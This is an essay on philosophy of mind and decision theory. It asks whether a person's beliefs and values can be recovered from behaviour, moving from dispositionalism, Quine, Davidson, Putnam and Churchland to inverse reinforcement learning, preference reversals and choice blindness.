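Ruth believes that 7,001 is less than 7,002, though she has probably never thought about it. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit, and she has endlessly many of them. Schwitzgebel notes that degrees of belief make this a bigger problem for anyone who thinks beliefs are stored sentences. If being 40% confident of something also requires a stored representation, Ruth might need one for every claim she has no settled opinion on.

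For a dispositionalist, Ruth believes that 7,001 is less than 7,002 because she would say so at once and would be puzzled if a calculator showed otherwise. It doesn't matter whether she had the answer ready or worked it out when someone asked. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller has a copy in a warehouse or prints one on demand.

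This reply removes the infinite store of sentences, but the map of Ruth's responses is also infinite. A modeller could write it down only as rules that generate the entries, such as a rule for comparing two numbers digit by digit. The rules would also have to reproduce Ruth's mistakes. If she glanced at two twenty-digit numbers that differed only in the fourteenth digit, she might say they were the same, and a modeller who had assumed her arithmetic was perfect would get her answer wrong. Dennett recommends starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards. The more regular Ruth's lapses are, the shorter the final set of rules could be.

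### Different answers to different prompts

Elga and Rayo describe a man called Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers immediately that she is the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. A modeller who recorded only whether Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H would be wrong about one of the two questions, because they would expect him to answer both if he believes it and neither if he doesn't.

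People can have information available for one purpose but not for another, even when they haven't forgotten it. Most English speakers know how to spell "dreamt", but struggle to think of a word that ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo also cite a patient with brain damage who could not report the angle of a slot, or hold a card at that angle when asked, but turned the card correctly as she reached out to post it through the slot.

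Lewis suggested in 1982 that a person's beliefs may be divided into internally consistent fragments that guide behaviour on different occasions. In Elga and Rayo's version of one of his examples, Andy treats Charing Cross Road as running east to west when he walks to Leicester Square, and north to south when he goes by train. Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an "access table", in which each row gives a type of situation and the information the person can use in it.

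The rows can also contain credences. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a single state of mind by a family of credence functions, one for each kind of choice. In each kind of choice, the person does whatever has the highest expected utility according to that row's credences. Suppose again that a lasting job in Bristol is worth 10 to Ruth, and that moving away from her father would be a loss of 6. Her credence that the firm will last is 0.8 when she talks to its recruiter, and 0.5 when she talks to her father, who once lost a job at a similar firm. With the recruiter, her expected gain is 8, which is more than the loss, so she would accept the job. With her father, it is only 5, so she would refuse. A modeller who gave her the average credence, 0.65, would calculate an expected gain of 6.5 and predict that she would accept in both conversations.

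A modeller could add a new row whenever the person did something unexpected, but the table would then only list what the person does and explain nothing. Elga and Rayo reply that the rows should be fine enough to capture as much of the person's behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. They give no formula for balancing the two. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than some other explanations of why people overlook what follows from their beliefs, but calls it "a crude simplification".

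### When circumstances hide or change a disposition

A person, like the packed glass, can have a disposition that circumstances keep from showing. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but doesn't say so because speaking would set off a bomb. In another, he keeps quiet because he is stingy. Neither silence shows that he lacks the belief. If Joe understood the question and sincerely denied having any beer, we would conclude that he didn't know it was there.

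Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule can separate the excused failures from the others. Our judgments seem to depend on how widely a person fails to show the belief. Joe would offer the beer if the bomb were gone, and he may be thinking about the beer even while the bomb is there. Someone who didn't know about the beer would fail to show the belief in many other situations too.

A modeller who only wants to predict Joe can treat "a thirsty guest and a bomb" as another circumstance with its own entry in the map. Inferring Joe's beliefs from the map is harder, because the modeller has to look at many entries together and judge which circumstances are abnormal.

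Dispositions are harder to map when the test changes them. If the offer itself makes Ruth willing to leave Leeds, the entry for "receives an offer" will show her accepting, but not that she was unwilling the day before. A modeller could look for that unwillingness in responses that don't involve an offer, such as how she feels when a friend moves away, but this works only if some of those responses are left undisturbed. Lewis's answer, in *Finkish Dispositions*, was to ask what a thing would do if it kept its current underlying property long enough to respond. But identifying that property in Ruth would mean looking inside her, which the map was supposed to make unnecessary.

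### Stable patterns in changing behaviour

A model of Ruth would be of little use if she responded differently each time she faced the same kind of situation. The psychologist Walter Mischel asked in 1968 how consistently people behave from one situation to another. Diener and Larsen studied this in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (1984), collecting reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, about 84 each. People's average responses tended to be very stable over time and consistent across situations, but single responses were seldom highly consistent. So knowing that someone is usually cheerful would not be enough to predict how she will feel at a particular meeting.

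Some of this variation may follow a pattern. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright observed children with emotional disturbances in various social situations at a summer camp and recorded several kinds of behaviour, including verbal aggression. Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children* shows each child's score in each situation, where zero is the average for all the children. The two children were about equally aggressive overall, but very different situations provoked them.

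An average can hide how a person's behaviour varies between situations. Suppose one boy scores 2 when an adult warns him and −1 when another child teases him, while a second boy scores −1 when warned and 2 when teased. Both average 0.5. A camp counsellor would need to know their profiles, not just their averages, to tell which boy to keep away from the teasing.

*Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* (Mischel, Shoda and Mendoza-Denton, 2002) reports that the way a person's behaviour varies across situations is distinctive and stable. Psychologists had usually averaged behaviour across situations and treated the differences as error. These "if–then" profiles (if an adult warns the child, then he shouts) are small, tested parts of the mapping from situations to behaviour that dispositionalists have in mind. They are evidence that a person can be regular without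 behaving the same way everywhere. But two children chosen to illustrate the point can't show how accurately a profile predicts the next outburst.

A profile also covers only the kinds of situation that someone has already observed, and Ruth may never have had an offer like the one from Bristol. To predict her answer, a modeller would have to know which earlier situations she would see as similar. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) explains the profiles by differences in how people interpret a situation, in how readily particular beliefs, expectations, feelings and goals come to mind, and in how all these affect one another. If a boy hears an adult's praise as mockery, his reactions to teasing may predict his response better than other boys' reactions to praise.

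## Why there may be no single correct description

Lewis expected the physical facts about a person to settle nearly everything about what that person believes. A dispositionalist expects a full map of Ruth's responses to do the same. Both allow for some ties and vague cases. Other philosophers think the problem is much worse, and that a modeller could know every physical fact about Ruth and still find that several incompatible lists of her beliefs were equally correct, or that she had no beliefs to list.

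### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Quine imagined a translator in the Amazon who meets a man whose language she doesn't know. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Look, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. He agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl.

A second translator suspects that the man's people believe in parts but not in whole objects. He translates the same word as "Look, an undetached rabbit part", such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. Every rabbit has such parts, so each yes and no fits both translations. The obvious test is to point to the ear and then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine's reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the test assumes we can already translate "is the same as". If the man's phrase means "is part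 of the same rabbit as", his yes fits the second translation too.

Quine thought a different argument went deeper. Two scientific theories can agree about everything anyone could observe and disagree about the rest. Suppose both translators accept the first theory. They match the man's sentences about observable things with their own, and then one credits him with the first theory and the other with the second. Nothing he is disposed to say shows which is right. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, and that nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation has an extra problem, because adopting a theory of nature settles the facts about trees, but the two translators have adopted the same one and still disagree about which theory the man holds.

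This answer requires two premises. The first, which Lewis would accept, is that there are facts about meaning only if the physical facts determine them. The second is that the only relevant physical facts are about observable behaviour. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz 2005) identifies the second premise as the assumption that leads Quine and Davidson from rival translations to the conclusion that there is no fact about what words refer to.

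Lewis's interpreter can also look inside the man's head. If one of the man's brain states tracks a whole animal as it passes behind a bush, and this state causes him to say "Gavagai", that seems a reason to prefer the translation "rabbit". A follower of Quine could still say that the state tracks a collection of attached parts. But he would have to assume that an odd interpretation is as good as a natural one, which Lewis's principles rule out.

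Several philosophers also object that Quine's conclusion would apply to our own words. If Ruth asked herself whether "my father" refers to her father or to his undetached parts, there would be no determinate answer. Most people would rather reject one of Quine's premises than accept that.

### Trading meaning against belief

Davidson, Quine's student, let his interpreter start with slightly more information. She can tell which sentences a person holds true, and when. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what they mean by it and partly because of what they believe. The interpreter can therefore attribute different beliefs to the person if she adjusts the meanings to fit, just as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can make either number larger by making the other smaller.

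Davidson's example is a speaker, whom we can call Nell, who says "blue" of things that most people call green, such as emeralds. Two schemes fit what she says:

| | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What Nell means by "blue" | Green | Blue |
| What she believes about the emerald | It is green | It is blue |
| Her sentence "That emerald is blue" | True | False |

If Nell adds that the emerald is the same colour as grass, and that grass is "blue" too, she is right again on the first scheme, but on the second she also has a false belief about grass. If she then denies that a clear sky is "blue", we have to attribute another false belief to her on the second scheme. We can make both schemes fit whatever else she says.

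Davidson held that nothing in the world decides between the two schemes. The interpreter has only the principle of charity, which Davidson took to mean making the speaker as intelligible as possible. But charity can still favor one scheme. If Nell calls all green things "blue", the first scheme is plainly better, because the second makes her wrong about lawns, limes and traffic lights for no reason. If she does this only with emeralds, the second is better, because the first would need a word that means green for emeralds and blue for everything else. The schemes are evenly matched only for some patterns in between.

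Many apparent trade-offs also disappear with more evidence. If Ruth says the Bristol job isn't secure, she may doubt that the firm will survive, or she may apply "secure" only to jobs that nobody could ever lose. A modeller could find out by asking whether she expects the firm to still be in business in two years.

Davidson thought the remaining indeterminacy was harmless. We could take "Rome" to refer to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of Italian cities. Or we could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true either way, and if we shift everything consistently, every other true sentence stays true too. *Davidson on reference* (Williams, 2012) calls the view that there is no fact about what our words refer to "seemingly incredible". Davidson could accept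 it because he thought we assign things to words only to work out when whole sentences are true. He compared the choice to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Both scales are correct, and temperature is still real. Quine, by contrast, concluded that there are no facts about meaning.

The comparison with temperature scales fits Rome better than Nell. Readings of 20 in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. But our two schemes attribute to Nell different beliefs about the emerald's colour, and because we state both beliefs in our own language, no conversion makes them equivalent. Similarly, the rain tickets fitted credences of both 0.3 and 3/17, which are different opinions about the weather. If several schemes still fit equally well after all the evidence is in, a modeller could record every acceptable scheme and treat as settled only what they have in common.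 For Ruth, they would presumably all include her worry about her father.

### Why there may be no exact laws of belief

Suppose a modeller has settled on one interpretation of Ruth. He might now hope to find exact rules that give her beliefs from the state of her brain. Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970) argues that there are no such rules. Davidson starts with three claims that seem to conflict:

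- Mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones. For example, people's perceptions and decisions helped to sink the *Bismarck*.
- Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events. A strict law has no exceptions.
- No strict law allows anyone to predict or explain mental events.

He reconciles them by saying that a mental event, such as Ruth's decision to refuse, is also a physical event. A strict law can cover this event when we describe it in the language of physics, but not when we describe it as a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* notes that Davidson at first assumed the claim about causes and laws without argument. He did argue that no strict laws can link the mental and the physical.

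Davidson's argument starts from the measurement of length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. If our measurements showed otherwise, we might blame the measuring method or decide that the rods weren't rigid. But we couldn't drop the principle, because without it we couldn't assign lengths to anything. He thinks a principle of rationality has the same role when we assign beliefs. A person's beliefs, desires and actions have to make reasonable sense together. If they make too little sense, we have no basis for saying that the person believes one thing rather than another.

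A modeller must interpret a person's beliefs and actions so that they make sense together, but physics puts no such requirement on her brain states. Suppose Ruth's brain was in a certain state on 200 occasions, and each time she seemed to believe that the Bristol firm would fail. The modeller adopts the rule that this state goes with that belief. On the next occasion her brain is in the same state, but she is buying the firm's shares and urging a friend to apply for a job there. The modeller will now look for an interpretation that makes sense of what she is doing, even if it breaks his rule. Because he must always be ready to revise his interpretation in this way, the rule can only be a rough guide. Davidson concludes that someone who knew the whole physical history of the world could not, from that alone, predict or explain a single mental event described in mental terms.

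Davidson says his argument is not a proof. He allows that two events alike in every physical respect may have to be alike mentally. He also allows that some physical description might happen to fit all and only the events of one mental kind, though we would never have reason to think the match was more than approximate.

Davidson's argument is most open to doubt in what it says about evidence. He argues that a modeller can't just choose one scheme of interpretation and state exact laws relative to it, because the scheme would have to be acceptable in light of all possible evidence, and we can't make such a choice. This is a good reply to any real modeller, who will always have more to learn about Ruth, but a weaker one to Lewis's imaginary investigator, who already knows everything Karl has done and would have done. So the argument is more convincing about what people could build than about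 what is possible in principle.

A modeller might also settle for less than strict laws. In *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, McGinn distinguishes strict laws from generalisations that hold only with some probability, or only when other things are equal. Davidson agrees that these looser generalisations often give good reason to expect the next case to follow the same pattern. A rule that correctly identified Ruth's opinion of the firm 200 times out of 201 would still be extremely useful.

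### Two people alike inside the skin

Putnam's duplicate planet, which philosophers call Twin Earth, raises a different problem. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) argued against combining two traditional assumptions. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. Putnam takes the tradition to be about "narrow" psychological states, which don't require anything to exist except the person in them. Jealousy in its everyday sense isn't narrow, because a woman can be jealous of her colleague only if the colleague exists.

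A man on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth are in the same narrow state, but the first man's word "water" applies to H2O and the second's applies to Twin Earth's liquid, which Putnam calls XYZ. The two assumptions therefore can't both be true. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the argument depends on the intuition that XYZ is not water. Someone who thought "water" meant any clear, drinkable liquid that fills rivers would say that the two men meant the same thing.

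*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) applies a similar argument to beliefs rather than words, without relying on unfamiliar chemistry. In its example, a man has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He is surprised, accepts the correction, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

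Burge then imagines that the man had lived the same life in a community where doctors and dictionaries used the word "arthritis" to cover the ailment in his thigh as well. Up to the moment he speaks to the doctor, his body, experiences and dispositions are the same as before. But Burge says that the man now has no beliefs about arthritis, because nobody there has given him the concept. His word "arthritis" stands for something broader, and what he believes about his thigh may well be true. His beliefs are therefore different, although he is the same inside.

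McKinsey accepts that the two cases seem this way, but asks whether they show that what a person believes depends on the community. A critic could treat the patient like Nell and say that even in the original case he may have meant something broader by "arthritis" and been right about his thigh. His reaction to the doctor counts against this. If he had been using the word in his own way, he could have said that he meant a different complaint. Instead he gave up his opinion, which suggests that he had meant whatever doctors call arthritis.

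If Putnam and Burge are right, a modeller has to add facts from outside Ruth's head. Suppose Ruth is afraid that the Bristol firm will go into administration, which she thinks means closing for good. In Britain, a firm in administration can keep trading. To state what she fears, and that she is mistaken about it, the model has to include how British lawyers use the word "administration". A modeller could look this up, but the model would have no clear outer limit, since Ruth relies on other people for the meanings of many words.

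The modeller needs less information to predict what Ruth will do. Burge's two patients would react in the same way to the same words from a doctor. Similarly, a map of Ruth's responses would show her turning pale at the headline "Bristol firm enters administration", whatever lawyers meant by "administration".

### Whether there are any beliefs

All these arguments assume that people have beliefs of some sort. Churchland (1981) argues in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* that they may not. Like Lewis, he thinks people understand one another through a shared everyday theory, called folk psychology. If that theory is false enough, beliefs may not exist, just as the spirits that alchemists thought were present in metals do not.

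Churchland has three complaints about the theory. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how infants learn before they have language. It has hardly improved in 2,500 years, so we explain people's behaviour little better than Sophocles did. And it is isolated from the rest of science, whereas neuroscience fits with biology, chemistry and physics.

He imagines a future theory that describes brain states as solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions. A sincerely asserted sentence would be like a shadow of one of these solids, carrying some information about its shape but leaving out most of it. He also estimates that the cable of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain can carry at least 200 million bits a second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. At those rates, saying aloud what the cable can carry in one second would take more than four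 and a half days. If the processes that produce Ruth's behaviour are this rich, a list of sentences about her may summarise them poorly.

One popular objection is that Churchland's view refutes itself, because he can't believe it if there are no beliefs. He replies that someone in the seventeenth century could have used the same argument to defend "vital spirit", the substance that supposedly made things alive. If a person who denied vital spirit were right, he would have none, so he would be dead and his denial would be meaningless. Both arguments assume the theory in dispute.

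A better objection is that folk psychology's failures don't show that it is false. It doesn't explain sleep, for example, but most people never used it to. Churchland admits that it predicts and explains a substantial amount of behaviour, and claims only that we should take the possibility of its elimination seriously. Lycan says that nobody accepts without qualification that no creature has ever had a belief.

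Those who think of beliefs as abstract patterns or roles, as Dennett does in his own way, can add that a theory of neurons wouldn't show that the patterns don't exist. Churchland answers that an alchemist could have saved his theory in the same way, by saying that "ensouled by mercury" just meant being shiny and able to melt. But the theory that replaced alchemy was better at what alchemy was meant to do, which was to predict and control what happened to metals. Churchland credits the physical sciences with success in explaining sensory input, neural activity and the control of movement, but he offers no example of a neuroscientist who could predict Ruth's answer to a job offer better than a friend who knew her reasons.

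If such a neuroscientist appeared, she could model Ruth very well without referring to beliefs. She could also use the model to predict which sentences Ruth would agree to, and her clients might still call those sentences Ruth's beliefs.

### What a modeller could still aim for

The arguments all bear on interpretive completeness, but they threaten it in different ways and differ in what else they affect:

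| Argument | What it threatens | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Indeterminacy of meaning and belief | Interpretive completeness, if this requires one uniquely correct account | Predictive, causal and experiential completeness |
| No strict laws | Exact rules for deriving beliefs from brain states, and exact forecasts of beliefs and decisions | Exact forecasts of sounds and movements; causal and experiential completeness |
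| Externalism | Interpretive completeness in a model of Ruth alone | Interpretive completeness in a model that includes her surroundings; the other three kinds |
| Eliminativism | Interpretive completeness of any sort, since there would be no beliefs to state | Predictive, causal and experiential completeness |

Most people who wanted a model of Ruth would use it to predict her actions, which is why the entry on forecasts matters. "She will refuse the job" already interprets what she does, which is why Dennett's Martians would miss it, so such a forecast is open to the same doubts as a list of her beliefs. The doubts are very small if she says "No, thank you, I'm staying in Leeds", because that would count as a refusal under any sensible scheme. They are larger when the question is whether she will stay out of love for her father or out of guilt. Two good schemes might give different answers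 to that question even if they led to the same predictions of every word she would ever say to him.

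## Whether values can be recovered from behaviour

Love and guilt could lead Ruth to say the same things to her father. The same problem arises with smaller choices. Suppose the hospital canteen offers her cake or fruit every day, and she always takes the cake. She probably prefers cake, but she would also take it if she preferred fruit and always acted against her preferences, or if she took cake by reflex and cared about neither. All three explanations predict that she will take cake tomorrow.

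Two of them sound silly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that to reject those two, we need assumptions that we can't get from Ruth's behaviour, however much of it we observe.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using three things:

- A policy is a complete rule for what she does in every situation.
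- A reward function gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, for how well it serves what she values.
- A planner is whatever turns her reward function into her policy. It includes her reasoning, habits and mistakes.

The interpreters who offered Karl tickets for a prize assumed that he would choose whatever he expected to be best. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption because real people make systematic mistakes. They also suppose that the observer already knows Ruth's whole policy, and so can predict her perfectly and learn nothing more from watching her. The observer still has to find the planner and reward function that produced the policy.

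Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces Ruth's actual policy. Her behaviour is therefore consistent with her valuing fruit, opera or her own misery above everything else.

The three explanations of Ruth's lunch are examples of pairs that anyone can construct from any policy:

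| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Contrarian | Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Reflex | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake |

Observing Ruth in more situations doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because the rewards can differ from one situation to the next. Suppose she takes fruit whenever her doctor is in the queue. Fruit then has a reward of 1 in that situation under the rational explanation and −1 under the contrarian explanation, while under the reflex explanation she simply has another reflex.

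All this matters to someone who wants to order Ruth's lunch for her, though not to someone who only wants to predict it. If one option is worth 1 to her and the other −1, ordering the wrong one leaves her 2 worse off. A helper who doesn't know which she prefers can limit the risk by tossing a coin, which leaves her 1 worse off on average. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version: whatever a helper does, some reward function makes its expected loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

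A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published the paper, thought this part added little to Everitt's result and considered the argument about simplicity more novel and important.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An observer might hope to reject the contrarian and reflex explanations in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

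If a planner and reward function fit Ruth, applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy. That takes only one short instruction, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy. But all three explanations in the table can be built by adding a few lines to that program. The reflex explanation, for example, needs only "do what the policy does, and value nothing". All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits Ruth can be.

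Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's policy is a million bits long, and the reflex explanation adds 100 bits. A sensible account of Ruth would include which of her choices were mistakes and how much worse off each one left her. If this information added 50,000 bits, a search for the simplest explanation would return the reflex one.

Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that a sensible account would be longer as a conjecture, and it is the least secure part of the paper. They point out that such an account would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of one person would have to include the size of each such bias. They also say that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that nobody has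 found a simple way to work this out from behaviour.

A critic could reply that the shortest program for Ruth's policy might work by representing what she values and how she errs, since her brain may produce her behaviour in something like this way. The reflex explanation would then consist of the sensible account plus a few extra lines, making it slightly longer. Even if an account of Ruth is long, it may still be the shortest way to generate what she does.

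This reply may well be right, but it favours the sensible account by only a small margin. We can turn that account into its opposite by reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, which might add ten bits to its length. On a common version of the simplicity rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so the reversed account would be about a thousand times less likely. But a ten-bit difference can disappear if we switch to another programming language, and we are surely more confident that Ruth doesn't hate everything she pursues than we are about which programming language is right.

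### Assumptions about mistakes

People often agree about what others want and when others are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. Lewis's principles of charity and rationalization are assumptions of this kind, and they would rule out the contrarian explanation.

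AI researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but not always. Suppose Ruth takes cake on only nine days out of ten, so the odds of her taking it are 9 to 1. In the standard version, these odds equal *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *b* × *d*, where *d* is how much more she values cake than fruit and *b* is how reliably she follows her values. If *b* is 1, *d* is about 2.2. If *b* is 2, *d* is about 1.1. If *b* is −1, *d* is about −2.2, which means she values fruit more but tends to choose against her values. An observer can work out only the product of *b* and *d* from her choices, and so has to assume that *b* is positive to conclude that she values cake more.

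Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, but many aren't. If Ruth thinks only ten minutes ahead, her choice of cake shows that she likes the taste, but not that she cares more about taste than about her health. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this kind of error with simulated people. An observer who wrongly assumed they were noisily rational inferred their values far less accurately than one who knew how they were irrational.

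Inferring people's values from their behaviour requires an account of their mistakes, and papers differ on how accurate that account must be. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), inference that assumes people choose perfectly fails if that assumption is wrong in any way, whereas inference that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate many kinds of error. But none of the standard assumptions work if the observer is wrong about how much less the person cares about later rewards than about immediate ones. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more optimistic, finding that under conditions it describes as mild, the error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the account of how people behave, so improving the account would steadily improve the result.

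Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate account of how a person's values produce their behaviour, except perhaps for very narrow tasks. Even an accurate account may not be enough to recover those values. Many psychologists think people discount the future hyperbolically, which can make someone prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines three models of people who discount in similar ways. Under all three, even unlimited data would not reveal enough about a person's values to work out what they should do if they discounted the future differently. This is a problem for a helper who wants to correct Ruth's impatience while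 respecting her other values.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best. Suppose Ruth chooses cake over fruit for lunch, and her choices are never more than 0.2 worse than her best option. Then fruit can be worth at most 0.2 more to her than cake. If her choices are at most 0.05 worse than the best when she is well rested, and she still takes cake, then fruit can be worth at most 0.05 more. Each correct limit narrows the range of possible values or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that with enough suitable data, an observer can recover the values that determine which behaviour is best, without seeing anyone behave perfectly.

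These limits would rule out the possibility that Ruth is strongly contrarian, but not that she values cake and fruit equally. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use further rules to choose among the remaining possibilities. Setting the limits also requires a rough idea of what is good for Ruth, because without one nobody could know that her choice leaves her at most 0.2 worse off.

Another approach is to estimate a person's values and mistakes together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on AI models given personas with particular priorities. Estimating both together predicted new choices better than estimating either alone. But predictive accuracy can't show which of two explanations is right when both predict every choice equally well.

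### Testing people instead of watching them

Some biases cannot be detected by observation alone. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose Ruth regularly chooses between two cafés, and half the cake at one of them is good. If she experiences 40% of the bad slices as good, she will think 70% of the cake is good (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). Over time, she will choose exactly as an unbiased customer would if the cafés were really as good as they seem to Ruth. An observer who saw only her choices could only guess whether she was biased.

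An observer who can intervene may do better, provided the bias depends on what Ruth already expects. Suppose she is confident that one café is good and explains away anything that suggests otherwise. The observer could arrange for her to get bad cake there many times in a row. An unbiased customer would eventually go to the other café, but Ruth would keep going back. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough series of failures can distinguish the two types of customer as reliably as the observer likes. The test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on expectations. If Ruth overlooked some good slices but always noticed the bad ones, she would react to a run of bad cake just as an unbiased customer would.

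Armstrong and Mindermann's result still holds, because Ruth's policy already includes how she would respond to any run of bad cake. Biechy and colleagues can infer more from her behaviour because they assume that she wants good cake and learns from experience in a particular way. Without these assumptions, the observer couldn't tell whether she went back because she was biased or because she liked bad cake.

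### Looking inside the head

Observers might avoid some of these assumptions by examining how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want to win money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and be judging her chances from his confidence. She makes the same move in both cases, even though her values are opposite.

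If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if that was above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if that was below one half. We could then tell what she wanted, as long as the variable labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning.

An observer who scanned Alice's brain would still have to work out which of its states represented winning and which represented wanting to win. Lewis would identify them by their typical causes and effects, which requires assumptions about what wanting normally does. An observer who accepted those assumptions could use the scan to choose between explanations that her behaviour left open. Brain scans seem to me the most promising kind of further evidence, but relying on them replaces assumptions about behaviour with assumptions about brains.

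### Asking the person

Asking a person what they want is much easier than inferring it from existing records, and can reveal things the records don't. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible versions of a person who would leave exactly the same archive but want different things. Any method that uses only the archive must be wrong at least half the time about one of them, because it gives the same answers in both cases. If it is right about one version 70% of the time, it can be right about the other at most 30% of the time. A larger archive of the same kind doesn't help, but a reliable statement from the person does.

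But speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers it. A contrarian Ruth who always says the opposite of what is true could say that she loves cake when she hates it. To learn from her answer, the observer must assume that she is usually sincere and that she knows what she values. Few people would question her sincerity about cake, but psychologists have found reasons to doubt that people always have a settled preference to report.

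### Preferences that change with the question

Some psychologists argue that people often construct a preference only when someone asks for one. The best-known evidence comes from *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). In three experiments, 261 male undergraduates chose one bet from each of several pairs and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a smaller chance of a large prize.

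Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give one of the pairs of bets. The safer bet had a 97% chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier one had a 31% chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Their average payoffs were nearly equal, at about $3.85 and $3.93. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about a similar pair, with prizes in points. He chose the safer bet all three times. He also priced each bet three times, valuing the safer one at 400 points every time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. If he acted on all these answers, he could pay 550 points for the riskier bet, exchange it for the safer one because he preferred it, and sell that for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he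 said yes.

Chance could explain some reversals, since people don't always give the same answer twice, but not why this student's choices all favoured one bet while his prices all favoured the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. They later found the same pattern in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

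### Defending choices they didn't make

People seem not to notice when someone swaps what they chose for what they rejected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

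People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The total was no more than 26% even including people who said afterwards that they had noticed. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Some people gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected, while others gave reasons that applied only to their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in front of them looked solemn. On average, people's explanations of swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of real ones.

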